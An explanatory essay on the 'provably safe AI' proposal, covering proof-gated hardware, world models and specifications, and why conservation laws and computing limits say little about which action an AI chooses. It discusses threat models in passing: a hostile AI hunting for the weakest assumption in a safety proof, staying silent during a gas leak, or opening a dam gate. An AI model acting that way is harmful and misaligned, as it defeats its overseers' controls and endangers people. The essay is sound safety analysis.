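# Can proofs grounded in physics guarantee how advanced AI behaves?

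## What does it mean to say that AI safety could rest on the laws of physics?

Provably safe AI is a proposal within AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It would control very capable AI systems by mathematical proof, backed by hardware that acts only when a valid proof allows it. The proposal is motivated by the worry that a system more intelligent than the people guarding it may find a way past any safeguard that only makes harm difficult. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) looked for barriers that hold however clever the adversary is. They wrote that no matter how intelligent a system becomes, it "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is ...". Omohundro soon added physics, writing in the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, a review of the paper on the forum LessWrong, that mathematical proof and the laws of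 physics are the "only two absolute guarantees that we have".

The idea is older than that exchange. Steve Omohundro, who runs the company Beneficial AI Research, had been arguing for it for a decade. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), he called proof the best current technique for guaranteeing that a system is safe. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark came to the idea through a 2018 conference talk on making AI intelligible. Both built on computer science going back to 1949, when Alan Turing showed how to prove a program correct. In their view, the difference by 2023 was that AI had started to get good at finding proofs. Finding a proof means searching an enormous space of candidates, but checking one takes little computation, and Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that takes about 300 lines of Python. People could then use a proof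 written by an AI they do not trust, as long as they trust the checker and understand the statement proved. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote with fifteen others, describes a broader family of approaches that includes provably safe AI.

### The basic terms

The requirement that a delivery drone must not hurt anyone is too vague to prove mathematically. A *specification* is a precise statement of the property a system must have, for instance that the drone never reaches a person while it is still moving. But a pedestrian can still get hurt by walking into the spinning rotors of a hovering drone, even though the drone has met this specification.

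A *proof* is a chain of steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule from the starting assumptions or earlier steps, so a simple program can check it. Proving anything about the drone also requires a *world model*, a formal description of its surroundings that the proof takes as given, such as how fast people walk and how strong the wind gets. The result is a *guarantee*, a proven statement that the specification holds, or fails with at most some stated probability, if the listed assumptions are true. Most of the dispute over provably safe AI is about whether those assumptions are true.

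Physics can enter a proof as a constraint or as a dynamical model. A *constraint* rules out some states or histories of a system without determining which of the rest will occur. For example, nothing travels faster than light, so a drone in a depot three kilometres from a school cannot reach the school within the next ten microseconds. This is certain, but the time is too short to be useful. A *dynamical model* describes how a system's state changes over time, so that one can calculate or bound its future. If an engineer calculates from the motors' thrust and the air's drag that the drone can fly at most 20 metres per second, then it needs at least 150 seconds to reach the school. This bound is more useful but less secure, because a strong tailwind or a better motor could make it false, and neither could affect the bound set by the speed of light.

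### Three readings of the claim

An AI cannot break a law of nature. This protects the pedestrian only if hitting a pedestrian would break one, or if something else connects the law to the harm. The connection has to be an implication of roughly this form:

L + D + E ⇒ S

Let L stand for the laws of nature, D for a description of the device, E for assumptions about its surroundings and S for the specification. If someone has proved that L, D and E together imply S, and the specification still fails, then at least one of L, D and E was false, and hardly anyone would suspect L. The meaning of the claim that safety could rest on physics depends on which of the three the guarantee mainly relies on.

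On the *natural-law reading*, L alone provides the guarantee, because the harm itself would violate the laws of physics. Tegmark (2023), in a short December talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, came close to this reading when he described the aim as harm "being impossible according to the laws of physics". Taken literally, this is false for the drone, because energy and momentum balance when it flies into a cyclist, as they do in any other collision. It is also false for his own examples, a stolen nuclear launch code and a designed pandemic, which are both physically possible. He presumably meant that the harm becomes impossible once people have built the right machinery to prevent it.

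This is the *hardware reading*, which depends mainly on D. The 2023 paper proposes provably compliant hardware, devices that physically act only when a formally specified rule is met. In the drone's case, a chip between the battery and motors would pass current only after checking a proof that the flight plan meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro call such guarantees "analogous to immutable laws of physics", but only as far as software is concerned. No program running on the drone can turn the rotors unless the chip passes current, just as no program can send a signal faster than light. But a person could bypass the chip by wiring the motors directly to the battery. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), Omohundro acknowledged that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers, though he hopes that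 for the most critical infrastructure the class could be every agent that obeys the laws of physics.

Even a perfect chip checks only that the flight plan comes with a valid proof. The flight could still hurt someone if the proof made wrong assumptions about streets, wind or people. In the *model reading*, E therefore matters as much as D. One derives a model of the drone and its surroundings from physics and proves that the behavior is safe within that model. Goldhaber and Omohundro describe this part of the program as "formal methods grounded in mathematical physics".

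To see how such a proof works, suppose the drone flies in a straight line at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared.

- Braking takes 3 seconds and 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres.
- The computer needs 0.2 seconds to react, which adds 3 metres.
- A person walking towards the drone at 2 metres per second covers 6.4 metres in those 3.2 seconds.

The total is 31.9 metres, so if the camera detects every person at 32 metres or more, the drone never reaches anyone while moving. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the total rises to 39 metres, and the drone can hit a person it detected at 32. The algebra is still valid. Newton's laws determine the form of the equations, but the braking rate, the walking speed and the camera's range are measurements or guesses that no law of nature guarantees.

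Tegmark and Omohundro rely on both the hardware reading and the model reading without separating them. Their chips and contracts belong to the hardware reading. Their promise that drones would not fly, and DNA synthesis machines would not run, without a proof of safety also needs the model reading, because people's safety depends on facts about them and their surroundings. The certainty that makes the proposal attractive comes from the natural-law reading and does not automatically carry over to the other two.

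### Have the authors changed their position?

Neither Tegmark nor Omohundro has withdrawn the claim. In August 2024, commenting on his post with Goldhaber, Omohundro still wrote that the laws of physics put an absolute constraint on what AIs can do, though he added that using this is not easy. He also conceded that a complete guarantee is often out of reach for probabilistic programs, and that one proves a limit on the probability of failure instead. Tegmark had already allowed for this in his 2023 talk, when he asked for quantitative safety bounds "at least", and Dalrymple and colleagues made quantitative guarantees, stated relative to a world model, the core of their framework. Limiting the probability of failure is a more modest aim than making failure impossible, and probably a more defensible one.

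Since then, the two have stressed different things. Omohundro's later essay, *Regulating AGI*, keeps the gatekeeper. An AI proposes an action together with a proof that the action obeys the rules, and secure hardware or a blockchain carries out the action only if the proof checks. In *Provably Safe AI*, a second talk under the old title, Tegmark (2025) wants people to stop planning to deploy their most powerful neural networks. Instead, they should use the networks to discover algorithms, then extract what the networks have learned into formally verified software, which he calls vericoding. He reported that when humans wrote only the specification, AI systems produced verified code for 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He didn't appeal to physical law in that talk, and for software he hardly needs to. The 2023 paper had already predicted that powerful deployed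 systems would generally not be neural networks, so this looks more like a change of emphasis than a change of mind.

### Proofs and the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the best-known objection to the program, argues that proofs apply to symbol systems with fully specified rules and not to the world, because physics, chemistry and biology provide no complete rules for it. A proof about a machine therefore describes at best a rough approximation of the machine, and holds only for a short time.

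The tailwind is an example of this, and the objection is correct that D and E are never certain in the way a theorem is. But an approximation can err in a known direction. Omohundro answered a similar doubt in the comments on the 2024 post by saying that the proofs he has in mind put bounds on a system rather than simulate it, using a range of behavior wide enough to contain whatever really happens. For example, an engineer who assumes only that the drone brakes at 3 metres per second squared or better has allowed for the tailwind without predicting it. It is harder to know how often anyone can find such bounds for the harms people fear from advanced AI, and Dickson's doubts are strongest on that point.

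The dependence on assumptions also weakens an argument that proof is indispensable. Tegmark and Omohundro invoke Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. But the theorem guarantees only that the property is violated in some world that fits the axioms, which may not be the actual world. For example, if the axioms leave out the fact that a drone's battery is flat, its safety can't be proved from them, even though the drone is harmless. A missing proof is still a reason for suspicion, especially for software, where the axioms can describe the system almost completely, but it is weaker evidence about a street, which is harder to describe completely.

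### When is a guarantee meaningful?

A guarantee can be true and properly proved but still be of little use. To be useful, it should rule out a harm that matters, rest on assumptions people can check, and leave the system able to do its job.

The ten-microsecond guarantee is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but too weak to rule out any harm that people fear. A guarantee can also fail, less obviously, because of its specification. One commenter under the LessWrong review pointed out that the machinery that certifies "this plane will not fly into buildings" would equally certify a plane that flies into any building its owner names. Another doubted that anybody could define "virus", "terrorist" or "help" as mathematical properties of what an AI's sensors pick up. Omohundro replied that coarse constraints are enough to prevent existentially bad outcomes, and the 2023 paper gives examples of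 requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. That answer is good for computer security but works less well for the drone, which could deliver poison without touching anyone.

Some of the proof's assumptions can be measured in a field test, such as how far away the camera detects a pedestrian. It is much harder to establish that the drone on the launch pad matches the one described in the proof. Dickson raises this problem for DNA synthesis machines, where a buyer would have to rule out hidden backdoors and manufacturing defects down to the transistors. Omohundro similarly notes that an engineer's model of a steel beam stops applying if an adversary has tampered with the beam's manufacture. Adversaries make this condition stricter than it is in ordinary engineering, because a hostile AI might look for the weakest assumption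 in a proof.

Usefulness is the condition that safety arguments most often neglect. A drone bolted to its shelf satisfies the specification perfectly, but it is useless. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the 2024 framework paper, challenged its supporters in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post. He asked them to write a world model and a specification for a biology lab that block unsafe outcomes without also blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a scientist who works on keeping dangerous DNA out of the wrong hands. Esvelt's work presumably looks, from the outside, like some of what the specification is meant to stop.

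Meeting one of these conditions makes the others harder to meet, and the drone's brakes show how much harder. If the drone's camera sees 32 metres and we assume it can brake at 5 metres per second squared or more, the proof allows it to fly at 15 metres per second. If we assume only 3 metres per second squared, which is easier to be sure of, the same proof allows about 11 metres per second, and if we assume only 1, it allows about 6. With no assumption about braking, the proof covers only a drone that stays parked.

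## What can be proved from constraints alone, without knowing how a system moves?

The drone whose permitted speed fell from 15 metres per second to 6 as the assumption about its brakes became more cautious is an instance of a general rule about proof. Call one complete course of events a *history*. A drone's history lists where it is and how fast it is going at every moment. Any set of assumptions allows some histories and rules out others, and a property such as "never touches a person while moving" holds in some histories and fails in others. The assumptions guarantee the property if every history they allow has it. If H(A) is the set of histories that the assumptions A allow, and [P] is the set of histories that have the property P, then

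A guarantees P exactly when H(A) ⊆ [P].

*Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) treats a constraint as a set of histories. A system satisfies the constraint if every possible history of the system belongs to that set.

Dropping an assumption can add histories to H(A) but never removes any. So a stronger set of assumptions guarantees everything a weaker set does, and much more. A single allowed history, however strange, is enough to show that the assumptions don't guarantee a property it lacks.

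The rule applies to mathematics and physics themselves, the two sources of certainty that Omohundro named. *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time* (2021), a philosophical account of laws as constraints, observes that mathematical laws are compatible with "more models" than physical laws are. Arithmetic holds whatever the world is like, so arithmetic alone can't determine where a drone will be. Physical laws narrow the possible histories but still allow an enormous number of them.

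Throwing away information has the same effect as dropping an assumption. Omohundro gave a small example in the comments under Dickson's essay. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is 0. But a program that tracks only the range of each quantity, and doesn't record that both x's are the same number, has to allow for 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, so it puts the answer between −1 and 1. That range is correct but very loose, because it includes cases that can't happen.

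### A mass on a spring

In the same comments, someone objected that even if everything is calculable in principle, nobody could calculate a brain-sized neural network's behavior very far ahead, since even the motion of three bodies under mutual gravity is hard to predict. Omohundro, who wants proofs to bound a system rather than simulate it, replied with the example of the harmonic oscillator, a mass on a spring.

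Take a mass m of 1 kilogram sliding without friction on a spring of stiffness k = 100 newtons per metre. If x is its distance from the rest position and v its speed, it has kinetic energy ½mv², and the spring stores potential energy ½kx². Suppose the total is 2 joules. Then at every moment

½mv² + ½kx² = 2 J.

The potential energy, ½kx², and the kinetic energy, ½mv², add up to 2 joules, and neither can be negative, so neither can exceed that total. The mass therefore never goes more than 0.2 metres from the centre or moves faster than 2 metres per second. These limits hold for all time, whereas a simulation covers only the period simulated.

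The equation also ties speed to position. At 0.1 metres the spring holds 0.5 joules, which leaves 1.5 for the motion, so the speed there is about 1.7 metres per second. But the equation doesn't determine where the mass is at a given time or which way it is moving. That requires the equation of motion, ma = −kx (where a is acceleration), and the starting position and velocity. Energy conservation also permits motions that no spring produces. A mass that stopped at 0.2 metres and stayed there forever would satisfy the energy equation, with all 2 joules in the spring. So would a mass that reversed in mid-swing without slowing down, because v² is the same in both directions. The energy equation alone is therefore enough to prove that the mass never passes 0.2 metres, but not that it ever comes back.

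This example relies on more than a conservation law. Omohundro starts from the equation of motion and derives the conservation of energy from it: the total changes at the rate v(ma + kx), which is zero because ma = −kx. A proof that started from conservation would still need the formula for the spring's energy, the spring's stiffness, the starting energy and an assurance that nothing else pushes the mass. If the spring had softened to 25 newtons per metre, for example, the same 2 joules would carry the mass to 0.4 metres. The conservation law implies only that the total energy stays the same. Omohundro's example does show that a proof can discard most of a dynamical model and still keep a useful bound, which answers the complaint about simulation.

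The other commenter accepted the point about springs but thought it highly unlikely that complex cognitive systems built from neural networks have any such neat simplification, except for the rough rule that intelligent beings do what they think will further their goals. Omohundro agreed that such systems are hard to predict in detail, but said people can still put constraints on them and prove that they operate within those constraints. This reply changes the subject somewhat, because a spring's motion follows its energy equation without anyone's help, while people would have to build and enforce a constraint on an AI.

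The commenter's reply was an unproved judgement about what is likely, but counting variables and equations supports it. Two numbers, x and v, describe the spring's state, and the energy equation confines them to a closed loop. Ten masses joined by springs need twenty numbers, and the energy equation leaves nineteen of them free. A network with a million internal values would need nearly a million independent equations to be as tightly confined as the spring. A single equation could still be enough for safety if it involved the quantity people care about, as it does for the spring, but nobody has found such an equation for a large neural network.

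### When energy can get in and out

The spring's bound assumed that nothing pushes the mass. An *open system* exchanges energy, matter or information with its surroundings, and nearly every working machine is one, including any computer plugged into the mains. In an open system a conservation law becomes a balance:

change in store = inflow − outflow.

The energy balance is as certain as the law it comes from, but it sets no limits by itself, because any change in stored energy can be matched by some inflow. Suppose a motor nudges the mass in time with its swing and adds 0.1 joules each time. After 100 nudges the total energy is 12 joules and the mass swings out to 0.49 metres. With enough nudges it can swing out to any distance, and energy still balances at every step.

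Limiting the inflow restores a bound, though a weaker one. If the motor delivers at most 0.5 watts, the total after t seconds is at most 2 + 0.5t joules. That allows 0.8 metres after a minute and 6 metres after an hour, by which time a real spring would have broken. For a bound that doesn't grow with time, one must also know that enough energy leaves. If friction removes at least a tenth of the stored energy per second, averaged over a swing, the total levels off at about 5 joules, where losses match the motor's input, and the mass stays within about 0.32 metres. But the motor's power and the friction both have to be measured for this particular device. The friction also describes how the system responds when it moves, so the proof now relies on part of a dynamical model.

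One can avoid measuring the flows by drawing a wider boundary. *Laws of Nature as Constraints* (2021), which defends the view in its title, concedes that very few real systems are closed, but argues that one can enlarge a system until conservation is exact, if necessary to include the whole universe. That works as philosophy, but it doesn't help much with safety. Suppose a sealed box contains the spring, the motor and a 50-watt-hour laptop battery. The battery holds 180,000 joules and the total energy in the box is again fixed, so energy conservation guarantees that the mass never goes beyond 60 metres or faster than 600 metres per second. If we include the power grid, the bound is too large to be useful.

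### Why conservation laws are so dependable

Such laws are still attractive to build on because they seem to hold whatever mechanism is at work. That would matter a great deal if a hostile AI might find a mechanism its guards hadn't thought of. In *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*, the philosopher Marc Lange (2011) gives an account of what this independence from mechanism would mean.

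Gravity conserves energy, and so do electric forces. Lange distinguishes two possible reasons. Each force might do so for a separate reason, its own force law, which would make the general law of energy conservation a *coincidence*. Or it might be impossible for any force not to conserve energy, in which case the law is a *constraint* on the forces and explains why they all conserve it. Lange therefore means something narrower by "constraint" than a statement that rules out histories. By his test, the law is a constraint if energy would still have been conserved had there been additional kinds of force. He leaves it to science to determine whether energy conservation passes.

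His main example is Archimedes' principle, that water pushes a submerged body upwards with a force equal to the weight of the water displaced. One can derive it from the pressure of the water on the top and bottom of the body, or from energy alone. Suppose someone slowly lifts a 10-kilogram stone, which displaces 4 kilograms of water, by one metre. The stone gains 98 joules of gravitational energy, while 4 kilograms of water sink a metre to fill the space the stone left and lose 39 joules. The lift therefore takes 59 joules, which means a force of 59 newtons. In air it would take 98 newtons, so the water must supply the other 39. The calculation gives the exact force without any account of how water pushes, but it assumes that the water is frictionless and doesn't start circulating by itself. If energy conservation is a constraint, it also justifies the assumption about circulation, because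 a force that set still water moving would create energy from nothing. Otherwise one has to check, for each known force, that it wouldn't make the water circulate.

Lange (2012), in *There sweep great general principles which all the laws seem to follow*, points out that physicists believed radioactive decay conserved energy before they had much confidence in any theory of the forces behind it, though Niels Bohr was for a while a prominent exception. Someone writing a safety proof would want constraints that likewise apply to mechanisms nobody has described yet.

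That breadth weakens the guarantee, because a proof from general laws has to allow for many machines that chemistry rules out. Another of Lange's examples shows this. To calculate the entropy of two mixed gases, physicists imagine a pair of membranes, each of which lets one gas through and blocks the other. For most pairs of gases, no material could do this. The derivation still works, because the laws of thermodynamics hold whether or not such membranes exist. So if one mole of each gas has mixed from equal volumes at 300 kelvin, no device in surroundings at that temperature can separate them again with less than about 3.5 kilojoules of work, whatever it is made of. This is a good guarantee from constraints alone, but because it has to allow for perfect membranes, the minimum it sets is lower than the work any real device would need.

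Hicks (2018), in *What Everyone Should Say About Symmetries*, raises a serious objection to this picture. Lange holds that a conservation law may owe its special standing to a symmetry. For example, energy conservation follows, given a suitable framework of mechanics, from the laws being the same at all times. On his wider theory, such symmetries can be laws about laws, which would still have held if the ordinary laws had been different. Hicks replies that we have only our intuitions about what would have held, because we can't do experiments in a world with extra forces. In his view, symmetries are very general facts about events, and physicists carry them over from old theories to new ones because the old theories' successes are evidence for the symmetries.

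Hicks seems right about where the evidence comes from, and a safety proof needs evidence. If he is right, energy conservation is dependable because it has survived testing against every force anyone has studied, and the additional necessity doesn't make it more dependable. This matters little for a drone, since nobody expects to find a new fundamental force in its motors. It matters more for less secure laws. Lange himself gives the example of baryon number, a conserved count that prevents the proton from decaying. If that law only reflects the forces at work at low energies, protons may decay after an extremely long time.

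The independence from the force laws that Lange describes also has a limit. Energy conservation may survive any change in the forces, but only while the law connecting force to motion stays the same. Shi illustrates this in *Are Symmetry Principles Meta-laws?* with an example that Lange took from the physicist Eugene Wigner. In an imaginary world where force is proportional to velocity (F = mv) instead of acceleration, the laws are the same at all times, but energy isn't conserved. A mass on a spring would slide back towards the centre without swinging past it, and its energy, ½mv² + ½kx², would fall towards zero.

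Andersen (2017), in *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws*, doubts that a law has to be either a constraint or a consequence of the dynamics, since the same conservation law can play both roles in different contexts. This fits engineering practice fairly well. Energy conservation follows from the equation of motion for Omohundro's spring, but it is all an engineer can rely on when looking at a sealed machine of unknown design.

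Whoever is right about the metaphysics, these laws are both reliable and uninformative because they are so broad. Lange (2023), in *Explanations by Constraint*, describes a range of possible forces that extends far beyond the actual ones but still conserves energy. The histories that energy conservation allows therefore include those that any of these forces would produce, and the law can guarantee only what is true in all of them. A law that covers springs, gravity and electric motors alike contains only what they have in common. It leaves out the strength and direction of the force, which decide whether the drone turns towards the school.

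### Does a missing proof mean there is a way in?

The drone with the flat battery was harmless even though its safety had no proof, which counts against Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that any safety property without a proof can be violated. The claim relies on the completeness theorem, which is about *models* in the logician's sense, meaning any structures, real or imaginary, in which all the axioms are true.

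The spring shows the same difficulty more exactly. Suppose the energy equation is the only axiom about its motion, and the property to prove is that the mass keeps returning to the centre. In a real spring of this kind, the mass passes the centre about three times a second. But the axiom is too coarse to prove the property, because it also allows the mass to stay 0.2 metres from the centre forever. If the argument were valid here, there would be a way to make an undisturbed mass stay there, and there isn't. Adding ma = −kx makes the property provable without any change to the spring.

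Tegmark and Omohundro have a further premise, that even the largest computers have only a finite number of states. For a computer that runs undisturbed, this does rescue the argument. If the axioms describe the machine and its starting state completely, one could in principle go through every state it ever reaches. Either a bad state turns up, which is a violation, or none does, and then the list itself is a proof. (One doesn't need Gödel for this.)

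Without that premise, the argument fails even for software. For example, a program could search forever for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and open a valve only if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the valve stays shut, but the axioms cannot prove this because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, they cannot prove their own consistency. A real computer would run out of memory, which excludes this case. But a computer with just one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, a number about 2.4 billion digits long. A proof that exists may therefore be far too long for anyone to find, and a violation may be just as hard to find, even for a very capable AI.

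Finiteness also covers only the computer, while the harm happens outside it. As one of their open challenges, Tegmark and Omohundro propose approximating physical devices, from locks and motors to DNA synthesizers, as computations and bounding the errors. This is sensible, but each error bound lets more than one device fit the axioms. A secure lock might have no proof of its security, because a slightly different lock within the same error bound could be picked.

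How far the argument holds depends on whether an adversary can choose among the histories the axioms allow. Suppose a program is safe for every incoming message except one very odd one, and the axioms don't specify which messages will arrive. An attacker can send the odd message, so the missing proof reflects a real vulnerability, which a capable AI may well find. Tegmark and Omohundro are thinking mostly of cases like this, and they are largely right about software exposed to attackers. But no attacker can choose whether a spring obeys Newton's second law. If the axioms omit something nobody can influence, the missing proof shows only a gap in the axioms. Many assumptions in proofs about the physical world fall between these cases. For example, an adversary can't change the wind but can choose a windy day, and might be able to tamper with the brakes.

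An engineer whose proof fails can look at the history that violates the property and ask whether anyone could bring it about. If someone could, the design has to change; if not, the engineer can add the missing fact as an axiom and try again. Each added axiom makes more properties provable, but an attacker might be able to make it false unless it is a law of nature.

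## Why do conservation laws say so little about what an agent chooses to do?

If a guarantee rested only on laws of nature, an attacker could not make any of its premises false. But such guarantees help little with an *agent*, a system that chooses among possible actions. The laws limit amounts, such as the energy an agent uses, while the harm people fear from an AI depends mostly on which action it chooses.

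### Every message costs about the same

Suppose an AI answers a question with exactly 1,000 bytes of text, roughly 170 words. That is 8,000 bits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible replies, a number with 2,409 digits. Nearly all are gibberish, but the rest include every English text of that length, from soup recipes to forged orders to chemical suppliers and blackmail letters.

Writing any of these replies takes about the same energy, because the number of arithmetic operations depends on a reply's length and hardly at all on its wording. If a reply takes 10¹⁴ operations, an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, uses about 70 joules to produce it, enough to lift a 7-kilogram suitcase by a metre. This assumes the chip's best-case efficiency of 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Moving the finished reply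 off the chip adds at most 80 billionths of a joule, based on the 1 to 10 trillionths of a joule per bit given in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

An energy budget that allows the recipe therefore also allows the forged order. It can guarantee only what all 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ replies have in common, such as their length.

On some wires, sending a 1 takes more energy than sending a 0, so a tight enough energy budget would exclude some replies. But even if only the 1s took energy, and we allowed a fifth fewer of them than a typical reply contains, about 2⁷⁷⁶⁸ replies would still fit. The budget also wouldn't single out harmful replies. In the standard computer code for text, the digits 1 and 9 differ in a single bit, so flipping one bit turns "take 10 mg" into "take 90 mg". The second message takes a few trillionths of a joule more to send, but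 whether 90 mg is a treatment or a fatal dose depends on the drug.

Inaction is even harder to exclude with an energy limit. An AI that watches for gas leaks and stays silent during one uses less energy than an AI that raises the alarm, so no upper limit on energy can rule out the silence.

Nobody could check the replies one by one either. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ of them, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, and the MIT researcher Seth Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed only about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations so far. A proof can still cover any number of cases at once, as the energy equation did for every moment of the spring's motion. But it would have to prove something about what the replies mean, and a conservation law contains nothing about meaning.

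### How far the limits on computing are from real computers

Even if physics can't select the good replies, it may limit how much thinking an AI does. The best-known law of this kind comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat.

The argument starts from the fact that the basic laws of motion are one-to-one: two different states of the world never evolve into the same state. A memory cell that holds either 0 or 1 always holds 0 after erasure. The difference between the two starting points must survive somewhere, and if nobody keeps a record of it, it ends up in the motion of the surrounding molecules. The surroundings then have twice as many possible states as before. Entropy is *k* ln *W*, where *W* is the number of possible states and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so doubling *W* raises it by *k* ln 2.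 At temperature *T* this means heat of at least

*kT* ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at 300 kelvin.

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts for a year uses 3.2 × 10¹⁵ joules. At Landauer's limit, that is enough energy to erase about 10³⁶ bits. A proof that assumes only this bound has to allow for an AI that performs all of those erasures.

Real machines do far less with the same energy. JEDI, a German system, ranked first for efficiency in June 2025 with 72.73 billion 64-bit operations per joule (TOP500, 2025). LineShine, the Chinese machine that became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2026, performs 52.07 billion, according to IT-Online.

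| What the energy buys | Joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 K, Landauer's minimum | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| One 4-bit operation at the estimated ceiling for conventional chips (Ho and colleagues) | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One 16-bit operation on an H100, at best (Epoch AI) | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| One 64-bit operation on JEDI (TOP500) | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

JEDI's energy use per operation is nearly five billion times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, but each operation erases many bits. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes in 128 bits and returns 64, and the circuits in between discard many more. Ho and colleagues assume that a well-designed chip switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors for a 4-bit operation. Multiplier circuits grow roughly with the square of the number of bits, which suggests 8,000 to 800,000 switches for a 64-bit operation. If each switch erases one bit, JEDI uses roughly 6,000 to 600,000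 times the minimum.

Part of this gap comes from engineering. Ho and colleagues say that storing a bit reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy, and that charging the wires between transistors also takes a lot of energy. They estimate, with large uncertainty, that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports measurements on silicon memory cells that stayed above Landauer's limit however slowly they were erased, because such a cell can't start out in thermal equilibrium. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) models memory circuits and attributes most of the excess heat to discharging the capacitor that holds the bit.

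An engineer who knows the AI runs on such hardware can therefore prove a much lower ceiling than Landauer's, but the proof depends on a description of the chips, which the law doesn't provide.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid nearly all erasure. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs, so the gate has erased information. A *Toffoli gate* keeps both inputs and flips a third bit when they are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits, so no information is lost and Landauer's limit requires no heat.

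Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in such *reversible* steps. The machine runs forward, copies the answer to blank memory, and then runs backward to return the rest of its memory to its starting state. For the 1,000-byte reply, Landauer's limit would then apply only when someone deletes the 8,000 bits of the answer. Deleting them would take at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, while an H100 uses about 70 joules to produce the reply.

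Nobody is close to building an AI from reversible circuits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that the circuits would also have to be *adiabatic*, moving charge so gradually that little of its energy turns to heat, and Ho and colleagues leave reversible devices out of their estimate because they would require a substantial redesign. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) adds that ordinary chips lose 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and repeaters, where reversible logic doesn't help. A guard who has inspected the AI's hardware can therefore reasonably ignore the possibility, but a proof from physical laws alone has to cover it, because the proof was supposed to hold even against an AI that invents better hardware than ours.

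Quantum mechanics does limit reversible computers. A system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/2*E* seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Each logical step is a change of this kind. In 2000 Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, concluded that a computer can perform at most

2*E*/πħ operations per second.

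The limit on operations per second is the same whether the energy drives one very fast gate or a billion slow ones, because a gate with a billionth of the energy runs at a billionth of the speed. Lloyd applied it to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop". If all the energy in its mass, *mc*² or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, went into computing, the laptop could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. That is more than 10²⁹ times the capacity of the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, or roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second at 16 bits. Lloyd says ordinary laptops fall so far short of the limit because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles and because they use billions of electrons to store a single bit.

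Even a tight limit on computing would restrict only how much is computed. If each of the 1,000-byte replies takes 10¹⁴ operations, a 100-megawatt data centre could produce more than a million of them every second, and a single reply may be enough to do harm. Halving the power would halve the number of replies without making any of them safer.

The same is true of *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), the most ambitious attempt to use these limits for AI safety. It converts power and cooling budgets into ceilings on how fast an AI can improve itself. One result is that capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much of those budgets the AI uses, if the feedback from capability to further improvement grows no faster than capability itself. That condition is an assumption about how self-improvement works, and it doesn't follow from any law of physics. Even where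 it holds, an AI could double in capability every month, and the result doesn't limit what the AI would do with that capability.

### Setting off energy that others have stored

So far the agent has used only its own energy. Much of the damage an AI could do would draw on somebody else's.

Suppose a reservoir holds 10 million tonnes of water at an average height of 50 metres above a town. The water's potential energy is about 5 × 10¹² joules, more than a thousand tonnes of TNT would release. An AI with access to the dam's control system sends the command to open the gate. If the command is 1,000 bytes long, sending it off the AI's chip takes at most 80 billionths of a joule. The motor that raises the gate might draw 20 kilowatts from the power grid for five minutes, or 6 million joules. The falling water supplies the rest of the energy. Energy is conserved at every step, but the amount the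 AI uses has almost no bearing on the size of the flood.

Every trigger works this way. A small action removes a barrier that holds back a store of energy. No law connects the energy of the small action to the amount released, so the same match can light a candle or set fire to a refinery. Counting the reservoir as part of the system would restore a fixed limit, as counting the battery did for the spring, but that limit is 5 × 10¹² joules, the full energy of the flood.

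Tegmark and Omohundro write that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000". There are 100 million eight-digit codes, and all take about the same effort to enter. Launching a missile presumably took more than the code, but the only difference between getting past the code and failing was which digits somebody chose.

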